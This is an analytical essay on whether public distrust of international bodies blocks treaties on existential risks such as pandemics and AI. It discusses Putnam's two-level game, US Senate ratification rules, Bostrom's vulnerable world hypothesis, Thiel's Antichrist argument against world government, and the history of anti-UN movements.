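# Public distrust of international coordination and the prospects for treaties on existential risks

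## What distrust of international coordination means and how it can stop a treaty

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential, which is roughly how the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *Existential Risks* (2002). Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the definition should refer to early extinction, because humanity will die out some day anyway, if only with the heat death of the universe. Loss of potential also includes disasters that leave people alive, such as an inescapable worldwide tyranny. The usual examples of existential risks are engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

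No state can protect its people from an existential risk alone. A pathogen that escapes from a laboratory in one country can infect people in all the others, and an AI system that its makers cannot control would not be confined to one country either. States also have less reason to show restraint on their own, because a government that closes down a dangerous line of research gives up the benefits of that research by itself but shares the added safety with everyone else, and a rival may carry on anyway. The usual remedy is an agreement under which each state gives something up on condition that the others do too, so people who worry about existential risks often propose treaties.

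Many people distrust international coordination. Whether their distrust prevents treaties is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer because the term covers very different things.

### From shared data to world government

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes international arrangements by three properties. Obligation is how legally binding a rule is for states. Precision is how exactly the rule defines the conduct it requires. Delegation is how much authority states give a third party to apply the rules, settle disputes or make new rules. The three vary independently. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East-West accord on security and cooperation, was moderately precise and explicitly not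 binding.

For most purposes a single rough scale is enough.

| Step | What a state accepts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | It supplies data and takes part in joint assessments | The UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025 |
| Non-binding commitments | It declares an intention, with no legal penalty if it fails | The Helsinki Final Act; the declarations of the AI summits since 2023 |
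| Binding treaty without inspectors | It takes on a legal duty, but no outside official checks its sites | The 1963 test ban |
| Binding treaty with an inspectorate | It takes on a legal duty and admits outside officials to examine sites and records | Nuclear safeguards under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| World government | A higher authority makes and enforces decisions over it | None |

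The gap between the last two steps is much wider than the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) defines world government as all humankind under one common political authority. It also describes global governance, a looser term for rules and institutions that do some of the work of a government without a central authority that can coerce states. Even the most heavily legalised bodies, such as the World Trade Organization with its appellate tribunal, have no force of their own to make a state obey.

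Almost everything that states have agreed on AI so far sits on the two lowest steps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds only one binding international instrument, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which needs five ratifications to take effect. According to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), 18 countries and the European Union had signed it, but it was still not in force in March 2026. Proposals go much higher. LawAI's *International AI Institutions* (2023), by Maas and Villalobos, sorts proposed AI bodies into seven models, which range from building scientific consensus to enforcing restrictions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes one proposal for an International AI Agency and a chip agreement modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and another for a treaty with mutual verification.

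People can easily lose track of which step is under discussion. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that three founders of OpenAI called in 2023 for an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", which suggests inspectors. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also cites the IAEA as a model, but for a network that would share early warnings. Critics mistake smaller steps for larger ones. Some American campaigners came to describe Agenda 21, a 1992 UN programme on environment and development, as a plan for world government, although it was clearly not meant to be legally binding.

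Poll respondents can interpret the same question about international coordination differently. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people how far they agreed that their country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces" its national sovereignty. One respondent may agree with a data-sharing panel in mind, while another disagrees because they are thinking of foreign inspectors. The two might still vote the same way on any actual treaty.

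### Whom or what people distrust

The most familiar kind of distrust is of the international body itself. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway (2008) describes a group of academics, the "New Sovereigntists", who hold that modern international law takes too much power from domestic lawmakers and gives it to foreign states and international organisations. This worry would remain even if every state kept its promises, and it grows as a proposal transfers more power.

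Distrust of other states' compliance is a different attitude. Someone may have no objection to inspectors and still expect a rival to hide a laboratory or a data centre from them. Surveys can measure the two attitudes separately. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, used one set of questions to measure confidence in international rules and another to measure trust in the major powers.

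People may also distrust their own leaders, with some reason, because politicians sometimes use foreign commitments to get round opposition at home. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt posed as reluctant in public. According to the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Schmidt privately favoured the policy and "let himself be pushed", because he would have found it hard and perhaps impossible to enact without the summit's package deal.

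Finally, some people distrust the experts who warn of the danger. Few citizens can check whether an engineered virus or a future AI system could kill everyone, so most must rely on experts to judge the case for a treaty. Those experts can influence governments. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) credits expert warnings about AI with setting off rapid government action in 2023, including the first global summit on the subject. That influence alarms people who think the experts are mistaken or self-interested.

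A measure that reduces one kind of distrust can increase another. Stronger inspections reassure people who expect foreign governments to cheat, but they confirm the fears of people who dislike the inspectorate. Neither group gains much from inspections if it doubts that the danger exists. So a negotiator could not tell what to change from a finding that "60 per cent distrust international cooperation".

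### The two-level game

Putnam's model of the two-level game explains how domestic attitudes affect international negotiations. At Level I, negotiators bargain and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each side's constituents decide whether to accept it. Putnam calls this decision ratification even where no parliament votes, since an agency that must carry out the deal or a trade union that can wreck it also has a say. Constituents can only accept or reject the deal, because any amendment reopens the talks unless all the other parties approve it.

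A party's win-set is the set of international agreements that would be ratified at home. A deal can succeed only if it lies in every party's win-set, so the win-sets have to overlap.

Suppose two states are negotiating over how many inspections a year each must admit. State A's parliament will ratify any number up to 12. State B's parliament expects A to cheat and will ratify nothing below 8. Any number from 8 to 12 can pass. If distrust of inspectors grows in A until its parliament accepts at most 9, the two states can still agree on 8 or 9, which A's sceptics will like better than a higher number. If A's limit drops to 6, no number can pass both parliaments, even if both governments want a deal.

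Domestic distrust helps a negotiator up to a point. During the talks over the Panama Canal, the US Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that a treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators. But the same constraint makes foreign governments warier of American promises.

Putnam argues that the size of a win-set depends on the preferences of domestic groups, the rules for ratification and the negotiators' tactics. Constituents compare the deal on offer with no deal, not with a better one, so their preferences depend heavily on what they think they would lose without an agreement. Distrust of experts matters here because people who do not believe in the danger see little to lose by walking away. Distrust of other states makes the deal's benefits look smaller, and distrust of the international body makes its burdens look greater. Putnam also expects "isolationists", who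 oppose cooperation largely regardless of its content, to be stronger in large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States.

David Milne (2011), in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, used archival research on the Vietnam talks to challenge the model, and Putnam himself offered it as a metaphor that still needed to be developed into a theory. It is still a good way to keep track of who can reject a treaty.

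### Thirty-four senators

Ratification rules can let a minority block a treaty. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty before the president may ratify it, so 34 senators can block it if all 100 vote.

Every state elects two senators whatever its size, so 17 states can supply the 34 votes that are enough to block a treaty. The 17 least populous states, from Wyoming up to Kansas, had 25,158,105 people in July 2025, or 7.4 per cent of the country's 341,784,857, according to US Census Bureau estimates in a copy hosted by the contractors' association AGC.

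No real vote is likely to come near that limit, because the 17 states include Vermont, Rhode Island and Hawaii, which usually elect Democrats or their allies, as well as Wyoming, Idaho and Kansas, which elect Republicans. But the arithmetic shows that a treaty can fail despite support from a large national majority, so a national poll is a poor guide to ratification.

A treaty can also fail without the Senate voting it down. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains that the Foreign Relations Committee can decline to act on a treaty, which then stays before the committee from one Congress to the next. A simple majority of senators can also attach reservations that the treaty's other parties may find unacceptable.

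However, most US international agreements do not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Treaties in the constitutional sense make up less than 7 per cent of those made since the era of the Second World War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)*. Presidents conclude the rest in other ways, and they also sign many non-binding instruments. The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments in the U.S. Foreign Relations Law Restatement* calls the law on which agreements must go to the Senate "unclear and contested". The 34 senators who can block a treaty are therefore a serious barrier to a binding treaty with inspectors, but a much weaker one to data sharing or a joint declaration.

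### Where distrust takes effect

Distrust can stop or weaken a treaty at five points.

1. **Opening talks.** Governments may never start, or may break off, because they expect defeat at home. Putnam notes that the American and Iranian governments both seem to have wanted an arms-for-hostages deal in the 1980s, and that the talks collapsed once the public learned of them. Negotiators also misjudge each other's domestic politics regularly, so a treaty may die of opposition that was never there.
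2. **Content.** Negotiators may keep the treaty and take out what people object to. Abbott and colleagues observe that states often choose softer arrangements where concern for sovereignty is strong.
3. **Ratification.** A legislature, or voters in a referendum, may refuse.
4. **Compliance.** A state may ratify and then fail to pass the necessary laws, pay its share or admit inspectors.
5. **Withdrawal.** A later government may leave.

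Distrust reliably leaves a public record only when a state refuses to ratify a treaty or withdraws from one. A count of defeated treaties misses those that nobody proposed and those that passed because negotiators had already removed their substantive commitments.

### Cause or pretext

Governments have good reasons to exaggerate public opposition. Negotiators often open by saying "I could never get it accepted at home," and a leader who does not want the deal can use the same claim as an excuse. Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government chooses to break its word, from involuntary defection, in which it cannot win ratification. He adds that a government may present voluntary defection as involuntary, and that outsiders may be unable to tell the difference.

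The Treaty of Versailles, which included the League of Nations, shows how misleading the obvious story can be. It looks like a treaty that American isolationism killed. Putnam's reading of the evidence is that perhaps 80 per cent of the public and of the Senate would have accepted it in 1919 with certain reservations, and that Britain and France could have lived with those reservations. President Woodrow Wilson would not, and told the French ambassador, "I shall consent to nothing." (Opinion polls did not yet exist, so the figure for the public is an estimate.)

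To show that public distrust stopped a treaty, one would want evidence that the government itself wanted the treaty, ideally private papers in which officials count votes and expect to lose. The distrust should also come before the campaign against the treaty, since voters often take their view from an elite cue, a statement by a politician or party they already follow. Legislators from more distrustful districts should be more likely to vote no than colleagues from the same party with the same industries to protect. The most telling sign is how opponents respond when negotiators delete the clause people complained about. The complaint was probably sincere if the opposition shrinks, and probably not if opponents move on to a new one.

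Even sincere opposition may have little to do with distrust. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that societies may come to depend on AI and like its benefits so much that restraint becomes politically hard. A voter who opposes a treaty for that reason may still trust the UN.

### The kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence is enough. Philosophical argument can establish which fears are reasonable, but not how many people have them. Objectors' own statements give their reasons, but the loudest objectors may not be typical and may not state their real motives. Past treaties show actual outcomes, but there are few of them and each outcome had many causes. The pandemic agreement is a single case. Polls reach ordinary people, but the questions often don't specify which step on the scale they are about, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* concedes that public concern does not necessarily change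 policy. Survey experiments can isolate the effect of a treaty's design, but the treaties are usually hypothetical and no one is campaigning against them. Recent diplomacy on AI is the closest match to the cases that matter most, but governments' motives in it are still largely private. Studies of monitoring can specify what inspectors would need to see, but for AI they rely partly on tools that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says do not yet exist in a suitable form.

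## The argument for global control of dangerous technology and the fear of tyranny

Most proposals for treaties on dangerous technology go no further than inspectors. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the best-known argument that humanity may need much more. People who fear world government cite it as a sign of where efforts to reduce existential risk lead, though they do not always describe it accurately.

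### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Balls can't be put back, because a technology can't be uninvented. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck.

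Nuclear weapons show what Bostrom means by luck. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had instead discovered in the 1930s that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some glass and a piece of metal. Secrecy would have failed, because other scientists would have made the same discovery. In Bostrom's optimistic version, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live without glass or electricity under constant police surveillance.

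His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. If technological development continues, people will eventually draw every ball in the urn.
2. The urn contains at least one black ball. This is the vulnerable world hypothesis: at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition".
3. Humanity could protect itself by restricting technology, by changing people's motives, by policing individuals far more effectively or by governing states far more effectively.
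4. Restricting technology and changing motives give only limited protection.
5. A general ability to survive black balls therefore requires both very effective policing and strong global governance.
6. Both take years to build, and a black ball may give little warning.

The semi-anarchic default condition is the world as it is now. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal. No mechanism reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many act for money, power or convenience, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

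Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He sets this bar below existential catastrophe because he thinks a lesser disaster could also justify drastic measures.

He distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and they call for different remedies.

| Type | How the damage happens | Example | What could prevent it |
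|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nuclear bombs | Policing, plus global governance if some states refuse to police |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have an incentive to use a devastating capability | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate | Global governance |
| 2b | Very many people each gain by doing slight damage | A climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases | Global governance, plus policing if the damage is hard to observe |
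| 0 | People who are coordinating well misjudge a technology | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | More caution; policing and global governance do little |

The case for surveillance rests mainly on Type 1. If one person in a million would destroy a city given an easy way to do it, a world of eight billion would contain 8,000 such people, and the threat of punishment would not deter them. Bostrom estimates that even halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation with a new weapon could be anywhere from one to thousands. States would therefore have to intercept people while they were still preparing. He describes an extreme system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software classifies what the wearer is doing, and officials respond to anything suspicious.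 He calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world output.

Surveillance at home does not stop governments from attacking each other, so the case for global governance rests mainly on Type 2a. Global governance would also matter for Type 1 if a single attack could kill billions, because one country without effective policing would then endanger everyone. Bostrom compares a state that refused such policing on grounds of privacy or personal freedom to a failed state that shelters terrorists.

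He also rejects waiting until a danger is obvious. The superpowers feared annihilation throughout the Cold War and still achieved only limited disarmament. International agreements take time to negotiate, and he lists domestic opposition among the things that can delay them for decades.

### What Bostrom endorses

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. He offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of arguments for and against surveillance and global governance, and says he has left out almost all of their disadvantages because people already know them. He concludes that the hypothesis gives one reason to build these capacities, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. He suggests starting with limited measures, such as background checks in some laboratories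 and closer tracking of biological equipment.

Other scholars have reported the argument without these qualifications. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, summarise Bostrom as arguing that unknown threats give "a strong reason in favour of a world government" and unprecedented surveillance of citizens. Bostrom usually writes "global governance", but their summary is understandable because the governance he describes "could compel every state to do its part". He adds that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, a single dominant superpower could provide such governance.

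Bostrom also thinks some risk of tyranny might be worth accepting, even if safeguards could not remove it. A government could build a surveillance system in advance and keep it mostly switched off, but he admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be dangerous even if nobody intended to use the system that way. Technical safeguards might help, such as requiring several independent bodies to consent before anyone could see the data.

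The argument depends heavily on the word "general" in step 5. Protection against every possible black ball, including those nobody has thought of, does require something like the capacities Bostrom describes, but reducing the risk from engineered viruses and advanced AI may require only rules for those two technologies. Bostrom accepts that targeted measures give partial protection, so his argument supports a very powerful global authority only for people who think partial protection is not enough.

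### A government with no outside

In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), Bostrom used the term "singleton" for a world order in which one decision-making agency at the top can defend its supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a dominant AI system. The term does not imply that a singleton would be good or bad, but the classic objection to one is that it would probably become bad and stay that way.

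Immanuel Kant raised a version of this objection in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). He wanted states to leave their lawless condition, but he thought that laws lose force as the territory under one government grows. He thought a world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism", destroy the seeds of good in people, and finally collapse into anarchy. Kant therefore recommended a federation of free states that could not coerce its members. His view only partly supports today's sceptics, because he also thought that reason in principle required a state of nations, and he proposed the federation as a substitute because states would not accept one.

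Kant's mechanism depends on governments being weak at a distance, and modern communications have made them much stronger. That makes collapse less likely but could make a despotism last longer. The economist Bryan Caplan discusses this possibility in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), a chapter in a book Bostrom co-edited. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, while the Soviet Union and China became less totalitarian after Stalin and Mao died and less committed successors took over. The example of richer and freer countries also undermined belief in the system. Caplan argues that new technology could help rulers screen their successors for loyalty or live longer. A world government would have no foreign enemies to defeat it, and its citizens could not compare it with a freer country.

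Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries never fell, and at 25 per cent if it fell to one. He acknowledged that these were guesses, but they show how much of the danger he attributed to political unification.

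Bostrom concedes the main objection, that a world government would be a "single point of failure", because a regime captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better one. Courts, elections and regional governments could restrain a world state from within, as they restrain national governments, but if they failed nobody outside could help. Having many states carries risks too, because the rivalry that stops any one government from dominating the world also gives states a reason to strike first or to race for a dangerous technology.

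### Peter Thiel's version

Popular beliefs about a New World Order express a similar fear, and US officials have warned of "tyrannical control" in debates about AI. Peter Thiel has described how such tyranny might come about. He is also a prominent source of elite cues, having co-founded the payments company PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, made the first outside investment in Facebook, and financed J.D. Vance's Senate campaign.

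Thiel sets out the argument in terms of the Antichrist, the tyrant whom Christian tradition expects to rule the world before its end. In an interview that the Hoover Institution recorded in October 2024, he said he did not know how literally to take the biblical accounts. He started from two early twentieth-century novels that barely explain how the Antichrist takes over the world, beyond his hypnotic speeches. Thiel thinks nuclear weapons provide the missing explanation. Nobody would normally want a worldwide surveillance state, but people might accept one if they were frightened enough. The Antichrist would therefore come to power by "talking about Armageddon all the time" and promising "peace and safety", a phrase from St Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. That promise, though harmless in itself, becomes powerful when the alternative is the destruction of everything.

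Thiel contrasts two ways of putting the choice. "One world or none", the title of a 1946 film about atomic energy, leaves world government as the only acceptable answer. "Antichrist or Armageddon" presents two bad outcomes and encourages people to look for an alternative to both. He and Sam Wolfe repeat the contrast in *Voyages to the End of the World* (First Things, 2025), where they read several novels and comics as stories about the Antichrist, including *Watchmen*, a comic in which a billionaire fakes an alien invasion to frighten the superpowers into forming a world government.

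Thiel's other objections to a world state are more conventional. He argued that absolute power corrupts and that there would be "no outside left". He thought taxes would probably be very high if nobody could move away, and compared this to "East Germany with no escape". His interviewer suggested that a world government could leave most decisions to the smallest unit able to make them. Thiel replied that nuclear weapons and the climate have to be controlled from the top. He thought controlling AI would require the authorities to "monitor every keystroke everywhere".

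Thiel went further in four lectures in 2025. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, which draws on recordings, he called the modern Antichrist "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He named Bostrom, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as the Antichrist's "legionnaires", and listed tax treaties and financial sanctions as features of an "Antichrist-like system".

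*The Pope and the Antichrist* (Thiel and Wolfe, 2026) adds little to the political argument. It is mainly about whether Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living in the end times and whether he saw the theologian Hans Küng as a type of Antichrist. It mentions "totalitarian peace and safety" only in passing. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), in *Fortune*, describes the essay as a portrait of technology and climate regulators, but regulators do not appear in the essay, and the "legionnaires" come from the lectures.

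Thiel also misdescribes the views of Bostrom, his main opponent. He told the Hoover Institution that Bostrom's solution includes forcing people not to have "too diverse a set of views", and in the lectures he said Bostrom wants world government to stop science. Bostrom does consider changing people's motives but concludes that this would give only very partial protection. He thinks a halt to all technological development would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate for ever. Policing and global governance appeal to him partly because they could make it safe for science to continue.

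### Replies to Thiel

Many replies are about Thiel himself. Lichtenberg observes that Thiel's Antichrist resembles "everyone who would constrain his portfolio", and that Palantir's business depends on light regulation of surveillance. The philosophers Cesarale and Pasquinelli (2026) introduce him as a "data overlord" in *The Algorithm and the Antichrist*. His financial interests are a good reason to check his claims, and they may explain why he makes them. But they do not show that a frightened public would refuse a world state, or that a world state would be safe.

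A better objection concerns Palantir. Reason reports that the columnist Ross Douthat suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist could use the company's surveillance technology. A worldwide tyranny would need tools for watching people, and private companies and national governments are building such tools without any treaty. If these tools are a large part of the danger, stopping treaties does little to remove it. Treating Douthat's point as a charge of hypocrisy would again make the objection about Thiel rather than his argument.

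Another reply is that narrow treaties are not a world state. A treaty that bans one type of experiment gives nobody the power to tax, conscript or legislate, and its members can usually leave. The IAEA has inspected nuclear sites for more than half a century without becoming a government. Thiel himself accepts trade treaties, provided that sceptics of free trade negotiate them, so he needs to explain which treaties lead to a world state. His remark about keystrokes begins to explain this. Even a narrow treaty banning some AI research would need very broad powers if inspectors really had to watch every programmer, but not if they could watch a limited number of large data centres instead.

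History also counts against his mechanism. Fear of nuclear war was intense in 1946 and for decades afterwards, but no world government followed. Thiel and Wolfe acknowledge in First Things that the Cold War interrupted the "one world" project. Fear did help to produce limited agreements, which suggests that frightened governments can stop well short of a common authority. The evidence is not conclusive, because no city has suffered a nuclear attack since 1945, and Bostrom expects that the public would support extreme surveillance after several cities had been destroyed.

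Some critics are nearly, but not quite, right that Thiel's argument works only if the risk of catastrophe is small. In the first half of *Apocalypse Now*, a Hoover Institution interview, he argues that nuclear weapons and AI have apocalyptic potential and that people should take it seriously. He says that people should worry about both catastrophe and the Antichrist, but "way more" about the Antichrist, because nobody else does. Neglect is a reason to give a danger more attention, but it doesn't make that danger larger than a well-known one. To justify opposing a particular agreement, Thiel needs to show either that it would do little to reduce the risk of catastrophe or that it would make tyranny considerably more likely. He does suggest that a world state might fail and "you still get to Armageddon."

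He also believes that holding technology back is itself dangerous, because people in a society without growth fight over a fixed amount of wealth and turn to authoritarian rulers. *EA as Antichrist*, a summary of his views posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that he regards AI as the only promising way out of stagnation. On that view, a treaty that slowed AI could promote tyranny even if it gave no power to any international body. But Thiel says little about what states should do instead, which makes it hard to compare a treaty with the alternative. In the lectures he declined to offer a "systematic formula", and the 2025 essay ends with a prayer for "new miracles, new technologies, and strange new possibilities".

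Theologians and religious writers have questioned other parts of the argument. Arc Magazine disputes Thiel's reading of a verse in Thessalonians, in which sudden destruction comes upon people who are saying "peace and safety." The verse does not mention the Antichrist. Palaver's (2025) *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!* rejects the idea that Christians need a political power to hold back an anti-Christian world government. These replies address Thiel's argument, but a secular reader could accept them and still fear a world state. Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel in Rome* objects that Thiel puts anyone who slows technology down on the side of the Antichrist. Lichtenberg likewise complains that such a theory makes it impossible to discuss any regulation in good faith. Both are right that his theory discourages people from judging each proposal on its merits.

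The most useful part of Thiel's case, which does not depend on prophecy, is his worry that people who want "peace at any price" will not look closely at the terms and may end up with an "unjust peace" (quoted in Arc Magazine). Negotiators who believe the alternative is extinction may well agree to powers they would otherwise limit. That is a reason to write expiry dates, rights of withdrawal and judicial review into a treaty, and an opponent of world government could support all three.

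### A worked trade-off

The dispute is partly about quantities, and a simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows which ones matter. Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe over some period is 10 per cent without a new global regime and 4 per cent with one. Suppose also that the regime adds a chance *q* of lasting worldwide tyranny, which would be half as bad as the catastrophe.

If the catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 and the tyranny as a loss of 50, the expected loss is 10 without the regime and 4 + 50*q* with it. The regime is worth having if 4 + 50*q* is less than 10, which means *q* must be below 12 per cent. More generally, the break-even value of *q* is the reduction in catastrophe risk divided by the badness of tyranny relative to catastrophe.

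| Change to the assumptions | Regime is worth having if *q* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Tyranny is a quarter as bad as the catastrophe | 24% |
| Tyranny is equally bad | 6% |
| Tyranny is one and a half times as bad | 4% |
| The regime cuts the risk only from 10% to 8% | 4% |
| The regime cuts the risk from 1% to 0.4% | 1.2% |
| The regime also costs 2 units in lost freedom and income, even without tyranny | 8% |

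A small initial risk or an ineffective regime is enough, on its own, to make the regime hard to justify. Caplan suggested that endless totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, and anyone who agrees should accept only a very small *q*.

*q* is only the chance of tyranny that the regime *adds*. Bostrom points out that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one that governments would otherwise rush into during a crisis. If the chance of a crisis-driven tyranny is 5 per cent without the regime, the total chance of tyranny under the regime could be as high as 17 per cent before the regime stopped being worthwhile.

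Caplan's guesses give some idea of how *q* might differ between a treaty and a world state. His estimate rises from 5 per cent overall to 25 per cent for a single world country, an increase of 20 percentage points, which is well above 12. If the number of countries stays the same, as it would under an ordinary treaty, his estimate is only 0.1 per cent. The comparison is loose because his figures cover a thousand years and the example does not specify a period. But it suggests that someone could consistently reject world government and accept quite demanding treaties.

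A regime can also be better than nothing but worse than an alternative. For example, a narrow treaty might cut the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 6 per cent and add a 1 per cent chance of tyranny, giving an expected loss of 6.5. If the stronger regime has a *q* of 8 per cent, it passes the original test, but its expected loss is 8. It would be better than the narrow treaty only if its *q* were below 5 per cent.

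### Who makes the judgement

Nobody knows *q* to within a factor of ten, and how bad tyranny would be is a moral judgement that measurement cannot settle, so the answer depends heavily on who chooses the numbers. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp make this a central objection to the study of existential risk. They argue that a small, unrepresentative group of scholars has shaped the field around its own contested values, including the hope of a technologically transformed future of enormous value. Such a group may overlook dangers in its own remedies and recommend harmful responses, including the kind of surveillance that Bostrom discusses. They want the field to become more diverse and to open its judgements about risks and remedies to democratic deliberation.

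They take the risk of catastrophe seriously and, unlike Thiel, do not conclude that global cooperation is the greater danger. They object to a few people deciding for everyone else how to respond. Distrust of experts can make a treaty hard to ratify, and their proposal would also help with this, since citizens who had weighed the dangers themselves would depend less on the experts' word. But democratic deliberation does not guarantee a safe answer. Bostrom expects that in his easy-bomb scenario, the destruction of a few great cities would create strong public support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

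## Who objects to international bodies, and on what grounds

Most objections to international bodies are older than the study of existential risk, and few people who distrust these bodies got their reasons from Bostrom or Thiel. The objections come from groups that otherwise agree on very little, including American anti-communists, trade unionists, privacy campaigners and the governments of former colonies. Each group has some accurate complaints, and some people in each group have built false claims on them. Negotiators can change a treaty to meet an accurate complaint but can do much less about a false one.

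### The nationalist and religious right

The John Birch Society has campaigned against the UN for longer than almost anyone. Robert Welch founded it in 1958 to fight communism, and it began campaigning for American withdrawal soon afterwards, according to *Blazing the Trail to Get US Out!*, from the society's magazine, The New American. In 1960 Welch called the people who ran the UN an "army of slippery Soviet stooges", in a passage the magazine has since reprinted.

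The New American's *October 24 UN Day* lists ten reasons for leaving the UN. The best are constitutional. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, member states agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and American voters cannot remove most of the people who make those decisions. The John Birch Society, the magazine's parent organization, also believes that rights come from God and that a body that claims to grant rights can take them away. Like Thiel, it fears that a world government would have absolute power.

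Some of this is accurate. Article 25 is binding, and in 1961 the US State Department did publish a plan for nations to disarm in stages until only a UN force had significant military power. But the United States has a veto in the Security Council, so the Council cannot impose sanctions or military action against American wishes. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), four Supreme Court justices wrote that no treaty can override the Constitution, and later courts have accepted this.

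Other items on the list are false. The magazine counts ten secretaries-general and calls them all communists or socialists. The ten include the Soviet spy Alger Hiss, who ran the UN's founding conference but never held the office, and Kurt Waldheim, who later became president of Austria as the conservatives' candidate. The magazine also claims that the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 would eventually disarm Americans, but the treaty covers international transfers and reaffirms each state's right to regulate weapons within its own territory.

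For decades the John Birch Society had few allies in office. In 2003 Utah legislators defeated a resolution against American membership of the UN, although several hundred volunteers had raised money and lobbied for it (Deseret News, *John Birch Society forges on in Utah*). Writing in the society's magazine, Byas (2024) concedes in *End of the UN?* that relatively few American conservatives had ever called for withdrawal. Politicians have become more hostile to the UN in recent years. Dragu (2023), in *Get US Out of the UN Goes Mainstream*, cites a Fox News host and a member of Congress who were attacking the UN. During Donald Trump's second term the United States has withdrawn from 31 UN-affiliated organisations, though not from the UN itself.

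The idea of a New World Order reached a larger audience. In September 1990, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait, President George H. W. Bush told Congress that a "new world order" could emerge from the crisis, by which he meant cooperation among states against aggression. The television evangelist Pat Robertson used the phrase as the title of a 1991 bestseller, which claimed that bankers, Freemasons and the eighteenth-century Illuminati were part of a plot to create an anti-Christian world government. Critics pointed out that Robertson had relied on antisemitic writers. Members of the armed militias that formed in the 1990s expected UN troops to arrive in black helicopters.

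International organisations were becoming more powerful, and people could object to that, or to US soldiers serving under UN command, without believing in an Illuminati plot, which did not exist. *On the role of contestations, the power of reflexive authority* (Zürn 2020) describes how in the 1990s these organisations began to enforce peace, strengthened human rights protections and pressed states to open their borders and adopt free-market policies. The US Army placed some soldiers under UN command, and in 1996 it court-martialled Michael New, a medic who had refused to wear UN insignia for a mission in Macedonia.

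Agenda 21, the non-binding UN programme of 1992, provoked the same fear. One chapter invited local authorities to write their own versions. Hundreds of American towns and counties joined ICLEI, an international network that helped local governments with environmental planning. From about 2009, Tea Party and John Birch Society activists went to planning meetings to oppose cycle lanes and dense housing, which they saw as parts of a UN plan to abolish private property and move people off the land. The Republican Party's 2012 platform rejected Agenda 21 as "erosive of American sovereignty", and Alabama passed a law against it that year.

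Agenda 21 contains no plan to abolish private property, but the activists were right that its ideas had influenced local planning, that planning rules restrict what owners can do with their land, and that Congress had never voted on it. Negotiators can avoid a Senate vote by choosing a non-binding instrument, but people who distrust their own officials may find it more suspicious because the Senate has not voted on it.

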